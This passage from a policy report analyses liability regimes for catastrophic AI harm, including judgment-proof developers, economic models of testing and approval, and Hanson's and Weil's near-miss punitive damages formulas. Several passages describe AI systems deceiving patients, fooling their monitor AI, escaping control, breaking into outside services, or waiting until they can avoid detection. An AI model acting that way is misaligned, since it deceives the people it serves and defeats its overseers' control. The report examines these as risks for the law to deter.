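Victims may also be able to collect less than the company appears to be worth. Much of an AI company's value is the profit investors expect from future models, and those expectations would probably collapse after a catastrophe. A rich parent company can put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, and courts don't usually make the parent pay the subsidiary's debts. Weil adds that a judgment against a foreign developer may be hard to enforce if the developer owns little in the country where people were hurt. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

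Owners, however, can lose more than victims can collect. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt firm lose all its future profits as well as its present assets. In the model, a firm that is mainly at risk from a ruinous lawsuit may take more care than society would want. A firm that is mainly at risk of running out of money takes less care than the basic theory predicts, because every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

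Both dangers could apply to AI developers. An established company with a profitable search engine or cloud business has a lot to lose. A start-up that has to raise billions for its next model, while its competitors do the same, looks more like the second kind of firm. Trout describes the competition among frontier developers as an existential race for market share.

The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that safety spending costs a judgment-proof firm slightly less than it costs a solvent one, because the judgment-proof firm would have lost that money anyway if an accident happened. This discount matters little for catastrophes. If the chance of an accident is 1%, it is only about one cent on each dollar. As Trout notes, Shavell replied that the effect is less important the rarer the harm. It also applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not to care that makes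 them smaller.

A government rescue could weaken the incentive further. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, so firms in such industries may expect the public to bear their worst losses. Ramakrishnan thinks managers would still have a good deal to fear, because directors and officers can lose their money, reputation and power even if the government saves their company.

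### A $200 billion harm and a $5 billion developer

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could do $200 billion of harm. With no safety measures, the chance of the harm is 2%. The developer can choose a basic safety regime for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. He gives only these inputs, and the totals in the table are this report's own calculations from them. The two negligence columns assume that a developer that meets the court's standard pays nothing and that one that falls short loses all its assets.

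| Safety regime | Chance of the harm | Developer's total, strict liability | Developer's total, negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Developer's total, negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
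| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |

The developer's assets are one-fortieth of the harm, so under strict liability each dollar it cuts from the expected harm saves it only 2.5 cents. It therefore picks the basic regime, which costs it a total of $60 million, although society would be $1.61 billion better off with the comprehensive one.

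A developer with more than $8 billion would move up to the advanced regime, and one with more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive regime, even though $37.5 billion is less than a fifth of the $200 billion harm. So a judgment-proof developer may take all the right precautions if they are cheap compared with what it stands to lose, but it skips expensive ones. If the comprehensive regime cost $800 million, society should still be willing to buy it, but a developer with $37.5 billion would not.

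### Whether negligence deters better

Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would give this developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, and a better one than strict liability would. Under strict liability, the harm can bankrupt a company however careful it was. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing even if the harm is $200 billion, so better precautions can save all its assets.

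He is right about the advanced regime, provided courts would accept it as reasonable care. The developer then pays $50 million and has no further liability, compared with a total of $60 million under the basic regime. Even a developer unsure of winning the case would find the advanced regime cheaper, as long as it put the chance of losing below 40%.

But a court that applied the usual formula accurately would not accept the advanced regime. Moving from it to the comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so failing to do it is negligent. If courts insist on the comprehensive regime, the developer goes back to the basic one, as it would under strict liability. It expects to lose only $100 million even if it does nothing, so the threat of liability won't make it spend $200 million. A lenient court that accepts the advanced regime therefore gets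 a better result here than an accurate one.

An accurate court can help when the developer is richer. If courts require the comprehensive regime, a negligence rule gives developers with more than $30 billion enough reason to adopt it, while strict liability does so only for those with more than $37.5 billion. In this example, accurate negligence does better than strict liability only between those two amounts. Ramakrishnan says that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk, but in his example it also depends on what the precaution costs.

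His case is stronger where the precaution would make a catastrophe smaller. In another of his examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion of property damage and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer one, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

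A negligence rule might give a developer a reason to choose a safer release even when the possible harm is larger than it can pay. Suppose the developer has $500 billion and a 1% chance of causing such a harm. If it is sure to lose in court, its expected liability is $5 billion. If the safer release would give it a one-in-five chance of winning the case, its expected liability would fall by $1 billion, and it would give up as much as that in profit to make the safer choice.

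Ramakrishnan's argument depends on what a jury would do after a trillion-dollar disaster. The company's lawyers would have to argue that it was careful because the damage could have been five times worse. But Ramakrishnan thinks a risky release can be careless, and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is surely a large risk. If the jury agreed, the company would lose whichever release it had chosen, so it would have no incentive to choose the less dangerous one. His argument works only if juries are hard on dangerous releases in general but give real credit to the less dangerous ones. That could happen, but a developer would find it hard to predict.

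Ramakrishnan also argues that a company's chief lawyer can tell its executives that following the best testing practices will offer some protection in a negligence case. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and he expects more decisions to fall to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to risk. This seems plausible for precautions the industry already recognises, but it applies less to a new danger for which nobody has yet established a best practice.

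The main difficulty with switching to negligence for the largest harms is that courts would then have to judge the size of the risk, and these are the harms sceptics and worried advocates disagree about most.

In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a paper for the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis (2026) proposes strict liability for failures too large for any victim or insurer to absorb. This would help victims, who could claim whatever the developer had left without proving that it had been careless. But strict liability is least effective at preventing a catastrophe when the harm would far exceed anyone's ability to pay.

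Ramakrishnan expects the problem to remain severe under negligence, as under any liability rule, because lawsuits are expensive and courts make mistakes. He suggests making directors and officers personally liable for certain catastrophes if their company had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for the risk. They couldn't pay for a catastrophe either, but losing their own fortunes might worry them more than losing the shareholders' money. He also suggests extra damages for companies that neglect such checks, though these would have no effect on a company that already owes more than it has.

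In September 2024, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that ex ante regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now supports such regulation and says that these capabilities are emerging.

### Gambling for survival

Liability may even make a developer more reckless after a first disaster. A company that has done enormous harm may know for months or years that it will probably lose in court. Ramakrishnan argues that it could then have reason to "gamble for resurrection", taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to pay the damages and survive. An AI developer might do this by racing even faster to build a more powerful system.

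Suppose a developer has $5 billion and expects to owe $8 billion to the victims of an accident. It could rush out a new model that has a 20% chance of making $10 billion and an 80% chance of losing the whole $5 billion. The plan loses $2 billion on average, so a healthy company would refuse it. But this developer's owners will get nothing if they refuse. If the gamble works, they pay the $8 billion and keep $7 billion. If it fails, they are no worse off, even if the new model injures more people, and the victims of the first accident lose the $5 billion they would have shared.

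The logic is familiar from the economics of corporate debt, but the danger depends on how long the company's managers stay in control. A judge might freeze its assets, or a bankruptcy court might take major decisions away from the managers. New investors would hesitate to fund a company whose first $8 billion would go to someone else, and a frontier model is hard to build without new money. The government might also step in after a disaster big enough to threaten a major developer. The gamble is most likely if the company already has a nearly finished model and plenty of cash, and the courts move slowly.

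Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule might reduce the temptation, because the company would be less certain of losing and might worry that reckless behaviour now would turn the jury against it. The first reason holds if the company was reasonably careful, but an obviously careless company would expect to lose under either rule. The second depends on the jury hearing about the later behaviour, and a judge might well exclude evidence about one release from a trial over another.

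### Models that combine testing, approval and liability

Economists have built formal models of AI regulation that include the limit on what developers can pay. The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer who decides how novel an algorithm to build. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their harm to the public is more uncertain. The developer can test the algorithm on a small group of people before deciding whether to release it to everyone, and the test reveals exactly how harmful it is.

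Liability alone leads to the best outcome for society when the developer can pay for any harm, but fails when it can't. Requiring official approval for each release is not enough either, because developers still have a reason to create algorithms that are too risky. But mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when testing is cheap, even if the developer can't pay for the worst harms.

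Testing makes such a difference because the limit on liability matters much less when harm is certain than when it is a remote possibility. Suppose an algorithm would earn its developer $10 billion and be worth the same to its users, but has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The most a court could take is the $10 billion. The expected harm of $50 billion exceeds the total benefit of $20 billion, so nobody should release the algorithm untested. But the developer's expected liability is only $100 million, so it goes ahead. If a test instead reveals that the algorithm is harmful, the developer knows it will lose the whole $10 billion and has nothing to gain from a release.

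Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* summarised this recommendation as a combination of mandatory testing and limited liability. In the model, though, the limit on liability was an obstacle rather than part of the remedy, because the developer would behave better if it could pay in full.

The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes a different recommendation from the economists' earlier one. In its model, the developer can be more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs. The test may produce no information, and even a successful test leaves some doubt. The algorithm already exists, so the developer no longer chooses how novel to make it.

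If the developer shares society's beliefs and can pay in full, liability still works perfectly. If it is too optimistic, it releases too readily, like the developer in the winner's curse example. In an appendix, the developer isn't optimistic but never has to pay more than its sales revenue. It also releases too readily, and may skip testing, because it ignores harm above that limit.

A charge that the developer pays before release deters a dangerous release better than liability does. In the $5 trillion example, a charge equal to the expected harm would be $50 billion. The developer has only $10 billion of revenue to pay it with, but the charge takes all of that whether or not the disaster happens, so the developer gains nothing by releasing the algorithm. Liability would take the money only in the 1% of cases where disaster struck. Even with the charge, the developer tests on too many people,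 because it doesn't pay for all the harm that the test might do.

The policy that works in every version of the 2026 model has two stages. The regulator first decides whether the algorithm can be released to the public immediately or must be tested, and limits the number of people in any test. It then uses the test results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, although Anthropic set that limit itself.

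Some researchers prefer liability where developers know much more than regulators but mostly agree with them about the risks. They prefer testing and approval where the two disagree widely or the harm could exceed what developers can pay. Frontier AI seems to have features of both cases, since developers know more than regulators and people disagree widely about the risks.

The case for approval also generously assumes that the regulator's estimate of the risk is the right one to use. The model measures social welfare using the regulator's own beliefs, so the regulator can be wrong about the risk only through bad luck. A sceptic who thinks regulators exaggerate the dangers of AI would reject that assumption, and the model can't resolve the disagreement because it only shows what a regulator should do if the assumption holds.

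The economists' model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small test fairly safe. That assumption suits a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not a system that could escape its developer's control during a test, when it might have no users at all. The second stage also needs a release that someone can reverse, and nobody can withdraw a system that the developer has published for anyone to download. When the economists assume that a release is irreversible, their best policy is to allow it or forbid it at the start.

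In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model what kind of safety research liability encourages. They study products such as self-driving cars, where either the human user or the AI can cause an accident that hurts other people. The AI may also create an extreme risk of harm too large for full liability to be practical. They find that making developers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can improve welfare, even if it reduces research spending, because it discourages them from giving the AI too much autonomy.

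A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of autonomy and research if the research reduces the AI's risks in general. If the research is aimed only at the extreme risk, no liability rule is fully efficient. In the version published in The Economic Journal in 2026, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

The model is about cars, but the distinction carries over fairly naturally to frontier AI. Research that makes an AI agent more reliable would prevent many small accidents and perhaps some catastrophes, so a developer that pays for the small accidents has a good reason to fund it. Research on stopping a system from escaping its developer's control might prevent few ordinary accidents, so a developer could cut that budget with almost no change in the damages it expects to pay.

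## Charging developers for near misses

No court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or closes the courts. Hanson and Weil both suggest collecting them after a near miss, a harm that is small enough for the developer to pay for but could easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would pay for the injuries it caused and for the disaster it risked. If near misses are much more common than catastrophes, the developer would have a strong reason to avoid both.

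### Hanson's checklist

The foom scenario of runaway self-improvement needs many things to go wrong together. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that for every system that gets all the way there should be many that don't. One might try to hide its plans and fail. Another might take control of itself but lack the abilities to do much damage. He wants owners to pay more the closer their system comes, using this formula:

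D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages owed and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one, and lawmakers would choose both. N is the number of these conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
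- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owner.

Suppose M is $1 million, F is 2 and the victims suffer $10 million of harm. If the system met none of the conditions, its owner would owe $11 million. Meeting four would raise that to $176 million, and meeting all eight would raise it to $2.8 billion. M matters most when a system comes close to causing a disaster but does little harm. If a system that met six of the conditions stole $10,000, its owner would owe about $65 million, almost all of it because of M.

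A legislator who thinks foom is absurd could set M near zero and F just above 1, which leaves little more than ordinary strict liability. A worried legislator might want F to be 3 instead of 2, which would raise the damages when all eight conditions are met from $2.8 billion to $72 billion.

Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds this one fairly arbitrary and doubts that it would limit them much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. If F is 2, a jury's close call about whether a system was really improving itself determines whether the damages double. Weil also sees no good reason to weight the conditions equally. He seems right, because a system that fights its owners for control is far more alarming than one that can do a wide range of tasks, as any general-purpose chatbot can.

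### Weil's formula

Weil would charge for the risk itself. His formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post based on his 2024 paper about tort law and catastrophic risk, since retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is a sum of money here, unlike in Hanson's formula. It is the harm from catastrophes too large to compensate that a reasonable person would have expected when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share.

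The last part gives more weight to injuries that are closely related to the catastrophe. Suppose some precautions would halve one kind of injury. Weil gives that injury an elasticity of 1 if the precautions would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%. EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average for all the injuries.

For example, suppose N is $2 billion and a medical AI system does $5 million of harm by deceiving patients and $5 million by miscalculating doses. Fixing the deception would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, so its elasticity is 1. Fixing the miscalculations would hardly reduce it, so their elasticity is 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the patients harmed by miscalculated doses would share about $333 million.

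The weights change who receives the money, but the total is still $2 billion, so preventing half the dosing errors would not reduce the developer's punitive damages. To reduce them, the developer would have to lower the risk of catastrophe, or prevent every smaller injury so that nobody could sue.

### The clinical trial

In Weil's clinical-trial example from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the developer owes the hundred injured participants $100,000 each in compensation, or $10 million in total. The developer's system also fools a less capable but more trusted AI that is supposed to monitor it. Weil supposes that the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top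 of compensation.

The developer pays so much because it was lucky that the harm was small. The system may have cared only about finishing one trial, or it may not have understood its situation well enough to wait for a bigger opportunity. The people who released it presumably expected it to behave honestly. Since they were wrong about that, they could hardly have been sure that its misbehavior would be so limited.

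With the numbers used above, Hanson's formula would give a much smaller award than Weil's total of $2.01 billion. The system met two of the formula's conditions by acting as an agent and deceiving people, and a jury might also count the range of its abilities and careless monitoring. The owner would owe $44 million if two conditions were met and $176 million if four were. To match Weil's total, F would have to be about 13.5 with two conditions or 3.7 with four.

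### How large the award has to be

An award of $2 billion gives the developer the right incentive only if a near miss is certain. Suppose that only one such release in ten produces a near miss, and the other nine cause no injury that anyone can sue over. The developer then expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs society $2 billion. It would refuse to spend $500 million on research that halved the risk of catastrophe, because the research would save it only $100 million in expected damages. Full deterrence requires an award of $20 billion, and the same research would then save the developer $1 billion.

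Weil's formula can give $20 billion or $2 billion, depending on which measure of harm courts divide by. He defines the divisor, CT, as the compensable harm expected from the system. If there was a one-in-ten chance of $10 million in harm, CT is $1 million and the formula gives $20 billion. But he also suggests that courts could use the harm the system actually did, since its developer would probably withdraw it after the near miss. Dividing by $10 million gives only $2 billion, which is too little whenever a near miss was less than certain. Courts would do better to use the expected harm, although it requires one more estimate.

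The table shows the award needed for full deterrence of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Near miss certain | Near miss in one release in ten | Near miss in one release in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | $200 billion | $2 trillion |

A developer with $10 billion could pay the award in only three of the nine cases. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the size of the harms punitive damages can address depends on how common near misses are. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, they can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only 10, he thinks punitive damages probably won't make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

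Near-miss awards can still help a great deal when the developer can't pay them in full. At a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, the $10 billion developer would expect to lose only $20 million if it had to pay only for the catastrophe itself. If it could also lose everything after a near miss, and one release in ten produced one, its expected loss would rise to about $1 billion, which is fifty times as much but still half of what full deterrence needs.

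An award for extinction risk is harder to pay. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so the award for a one-in-a-million chance would be $80 billion even if a near miss was certain. The $10 billion developer could pay in full only if the chance was below about one in eight million. Above that, the developer would lose everything it has, whether the chance was one in a million or one in a hundred. Weil accepts that the award would be too big to collect if the risk had been very high, such as 50%. People who think the next frontier model has a 1% chance of killing everyone would therefore think its developer was charged far too little.

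### Whether juries can judge the risk

Near-miss awards bring back the disagreement about the size of the risk that liability was supposed to avoid. In the clinical-trial case, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion, even though the injuries would be the same. A sceptic can accept paying $10 million to injured patients, because a court can check that they were injured, but would see the other $20 billion as payment for an imaginary risk.

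Weil wants experts to estimate the risk by testing the model. For each way the model might cause a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would if it were capable. If those are 10% and 2%, that route adds 0.2% to the total risk. The total is a minimum, since the experts may have missed some routes. Weil admits that there may be no single correct estimate, and would let the jury choose any estimate a reasonable person could reach. But if reasonable estimates range from 0.02% to 2%, the jury could choose any award from $200 million to $20 billion.

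Weil points out that juries see how a system failed, and argues that they also have an easier question to answer than legislators do. They have to decide what the people who released one particular system should have thought about its risks, not how likely AI is to cause human extinction. If the system lied to patients and to its own monitor, that is useful evidence.

However, Weil is inconsistent about how far juries may use that information. In his paper, he instructs experts not to let the fact that the harm happened change their estimates, since the developer didn't know that when it released the system. On AXRP he took a middle position, that the failure can help show what the developer knew or should have known. The strict instruction seems fair to the developer, but it gives up much of the advantage juries are supposed to have over regulators.

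It can also produce the wrong award. Suppose one system in ten has a hidden flaw. Every flawed system produces a near miss and has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, while the rest are safe. Nobody can tell which systems are flawed before release, so the estimated chance for each is 0.2%. After a near miss, everyone knows that the system was flawed. A jury that used the 2% figure would award $20 billion, the amount needed for full deterrence. A jury that used 0.2% would award $2 billion, or $20 billion if it multiplied by ten because only one release in ten leads to a lawsuit. A jury that used 2% and also multiplied by ten would award $200 billion. The judge's instructions could change the award a hundredfold even if everyone agreed about the danger.

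Weil also argues that juries only have to be right on average. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so a few awards that are too high can make up for others that are too low. This works if the developer can pay every award. But suppose the correct award is $2 billion, and ten juries in eleven would award $200 million while the eleventh would award $20 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $10 billion can't pay the largest one in full, so it expects to pay only about $1.1 billion.

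Even if juries' opinions are evenly spread, their average award may not be right. If a third of juries choose 0.02%, a third 0.2% and a third 2%, the average award is $7.4 billion, nearly four times the award at the middle estimate. If 0.2% was the true figure and the developer could pay, these awards would make it too cautious.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and vary widely, and says developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. In the clinical-trial case, for example, a developer that persuades the jury that the risk was 0.1% instead of 0.2% saves $1 billion, as much as if it had actually halved the risk before release.

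McMichael (2013) cites some empirical evidence that today's punitive damages do not give defendants strong incentives to take extra precautions, and argues that large, unpredictable awards discourage useful activities. A published formula might make awards more predictable, but Weil's formula won't do so as long as one jury can award a hundred times as much as another.

Hanson's formula is better in this respect. Lawmakers would argue about M and F once, and juries would then decide only what the system had done. But the award may have little to do with the actual risk. Weil told AXRP that he would welcome a formula that tracked the risk well and used inputs juries could easily estimate. He said a legislature could write one into law, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to design it yet.

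### Malice, recklessness and the Constitution

Under current law, the clinical-trial plaintiffs would probably get no punitive damages, because they couldn't prove malice or recklessness. Weil compares recklessness to conduct so bad that even an ordinary unreasonable person would have avoided it. A developer that ran all the usual tests and honestly thought its system was safe would not have acted anywhere near that badly.

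Some economists and legal scholars have long argued that this requirement is a mistake. If only one victim in four sues, a careful but selfish company will take too few precautions unless those who sue receive four times their losses. This is true whatever the company's motives. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made an argument of this kind in the 1990s, and Calandrillo (2012) likewise finds no justification in law and economics for requiring morally reprehensible conduct. Weil applies the same reasoning to victims who can't sue because the catastrophe has destroyed the courts.

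Judges have not adopted this use of punitive damages. Weil suggests that many people see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, and are uncomfortable imposing them on a company that was only careless, or not even careless. He told AXRP not to expect courts to follow his advice when they hadn't followed the same advice from two far more prestigious scholars. He still wants plaintiffs to try, because a win in one state would be valuable and a loss might persuade legislators to act.

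The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996) concerned a doctor who bought a new car without knowing that BMW had repainted it. The jury put his loss at $4,000, and Alabama's highest court allowed $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court called the ratio of 500 to 1 "breathtaking" and rejected the award as grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct.

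The Court became stricter in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), which Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process* reproduces in edited form. An insurance company had refused to settle claims against a customer and misled him about the danger to his savings. The Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

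Weil's clinical-trial award has a ratio of 200 to 1, and full deterrence with one near miss in ten would raise it to 2,000 to 1. A limit of nine to one would allow $90 million, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion. The limit could be even lower, because the Court suggested in *State Farm* that when compensation is already substantial, it might accept punitive damages only up to roughly the same amount.

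Weil's best argument under these cases is that courts can consider potential harm. In an earlier case, *TXO*, the Court upheld a $10 million award partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost the victim millions if it had succeeded. $2 billion is small compared with a $1 trillion catastrophe. But *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) makes this argument much harder to make. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged the jury to think about all the other smokers in Oregon. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts.

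The participants' lawyers could answer that a catastrophe might have killed their clients too. A hundred deaths at $10 million each would come to $1 billion, which would lower the ratio to about two to one. But the Court has spoken of harm "likely to result" from the conduct, and harm with a 0.2% chance of happening is not likely. The lawyers could also use the danger to everyone else to show that the conduct was reprehensible, which *Philip Morris* allows, but they could not ask the jury to add up what those people might have lost, as Weil's formula roughly does.

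A state court would have a further problem, because most of the people at risk live outside the state. In *BMW*, the Court said that a state may not use punitive damages to impose its policy on the whole country. Rhode Island has about 0.3% of the US population, so if its courts could count only the expected harm to its own residents, the $2 billion would shrink to roughly $6 million, even if all the harm fell within the US.

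Legislation would solve some of these problems. The Court objected in *BMW* partly because the company had no fair warning of such a large penalty, and Weil thinks a statute might provide that warning. A statute could also set a high civil penalty that courts could compare with the award. An act of Congress would remove the worry about one state governing the others. But no statute can overrule the Court's reading of the Constitution, so the ratio and the ban on punishing harm to strangers might still defeat the plan.

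Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, argues that courts have been "blinded by proportionality" and have overlooked the use of damages to make companies internalise widespread harms. If the justices agreed with her, Weil's plan would have a much better chance. He has not given up on it. Harvard College (2026) listed punitive damages for uninsurable risks among the subjects of a talk he was due to give that February.

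### Who should receive the money

Paying $20 million to someone with a $100,000 injury might encourage people to take small risks with AI systems in the hope of a large award, or to present an ordinary software fault as a near disaster. In a note added to his post in 2024, Hanson suggested that victims should receive only a limited amount and that the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient. Weil would put part of each award into an AI safety fund.

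Giving the victims less makes it easier for the developer to buy them off. If each participant in the clinical trial could keep only $1 million of the $20 million, each would gain by settling for $2 million before the case went to court. The developer would then pay $200 million instead of $2.01 billion, and the safety fund would get nothing. A statute could deal with this by giving the fund's managers a say in any settlement, but they would then have to put a dollar value on the risk.

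### Catastrophes without near misses

The plan also depends on near misses happening, or at least on developers expecting them. Weil points out that there don't have to be many. If the law is clear in advance, developers might work so hard to avoid these awards that no court ever makes one. But each dangerous system must have a high chance of causing some smaller harm that reveals the danger before it can cause a very large one.

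There are good reasons to expect this of many systems. Some will pursue only a narrow goal, without trying to hide what they did to achieve it. Others may try to escape control before they are capable of it, perhaps by running internet scams to raise money. The OpenAI system that broke into several outside services during testing shows that AI systems can do alarming things without causing a catastrophe. But a lawsuit needs a victim who has suffered a loss, so a break-in that costs its target very little may not lead to one.

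Filan, AXRP's host, worried that a system that understands its situation might behave well until it was sure it could do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that even if that system gave no warning, a slightly different one probably would, so developers would still have some reason to be careful, though he conceded that the uncertainty was real. The reply seems weakest for the most capable systems, because the better a system is at waiting and hiding, the fewer small harms it will cause first. Trout doubts more generally that courts will easily find small harms related to the uninsurable ones.

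Developers might also learn to prevent the small harms without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose the $10 billion developer can buy a $20 million filter that stops its systems from deceiving patients in clinical trials. The filter cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%. The developer's expected loss from near misses falls from $1 billion to $100 million, so the filter is an excellent investment even though the catastrophe is just as likely. In theory, Weil's formula corrects for this by raising the award from $20 billion to $200 billion because near misses have become rarer, but the developer couldn't pay even the $20 billion.

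The same developer would gain nothing from research that halved the chance of catastrophe but left near misses as common as before. The award would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, which would still take everything it has. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways of preventing small harms might not reduce the large risks. He sees no strong reason to think this is likely, but developers would have a very strong incentive to look for such measures.

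Trout would charge developers a fee for each training run above a certain size, before anything goes wrong. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, about the chances of various disasters. To encourage honest answers, it would reward respondents whose answers were more common than the group had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. For a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $2 billion, with or without a near miss, and a developer unable to pay it couldn't train the system.

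If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil's fallback is official approval of each system before release, as with new medicines. Like Trout's fee, this would require the government to accept somebody's estimate of the risk before any harm had occurred.

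## Harms that cannot be traced to a developer

A developer pays for a near miss, or for any other injury, only if the victim can prove that the developer's system caused it. The victim usually has to show that this is more likely than not. In a negligence case, the victim must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he can safely take two medicines together, and he has a stroke. His lawyers discover that the developer skipped a round of safety tests. To win damages, he still has to show that the tests would probably have caught the fault, and that the developer would then have fixed the chatbot or held it back. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks plaintiffs will often fail to show this because AI systems are so opaque. Under strict liability, the man would only have to prove that the chatbot's advice led to his stroke.

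Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax rules that would otherwise shut out a whole class of deserving victims. If a company fails to warn customers of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the customers would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

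Ramakrishnan is probably right that a clearly careless developer won't often escape liability at this step. But these rules mainly help people who already know which company to sue. Someone whose savings disappeared may not even know that an AI system was involved.

### One harm in twenty

The company in the earlier example could spend $100 million on a programme that halves the chance of a $10 billion harm. If the chance is 5% and victims can always prove who was responsible, the company's expected liability is $500 million. The programme would save it $250 million, so it buys the programme. If victims can prove who was responsible only one time in twenty, the expected liability is $25 million. The programme would then save the company only $12.5 million, so it doesn't buy the programme.

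| Share of harms that victims can trace and prove | Expected liability at a 5% risk | Risk above which the company buys the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All | $500 million | 2% |
| One in two | $250 million | 4% |
| One in five | $100 million | 10% |
| One in twenty | $25 million | 40% |

At a risk of 39%, society expects to lose $3.9 billion without the programme and $2.05 billion with it, including its cost, but the company in the last row still doesn't buy it. If victims could trace fewer than one harm in fifty, the company wouldn't buy the programme even if the accident were certain.

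When harms are hard to trace, every developer has less incentive to prevent them, whatever its wealth or the size of the harm. Limited assets weaken that incentive only for harms larger than the developer can pay for. Poor tracing also changes the bargain between sceptics and worried advocates. Liability costs developers even less, which sceptics won't mind, but it does much less to reduce the dangers that led worried advocates to support it.

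### Hidden victims and criminal users

Some kinds of harm are harder to trace to a developer than others. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim can see that the money is gone but may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. A fluent fraudulent email looks much the same whichever model wrote it. Weil hopes that injured people can often work out which system hurt them. That seems reasonable for a chatbot's users, but much less so for people who never used the system, and his argument is mainly about them.

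If the victim does identify the model, the developer can still blame the criminal for the injury. Courts used to hold that a later crime broke the chain of causation between a company's conduct and the injury. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to hold that misuse breaks the chain only if the company couldn't have foreseen it. AI companies have warned so often about hacking and weapons that they would find it hard to call such misuse unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, and each state has its own tort law, so AI developers' liability could differ from state to state.

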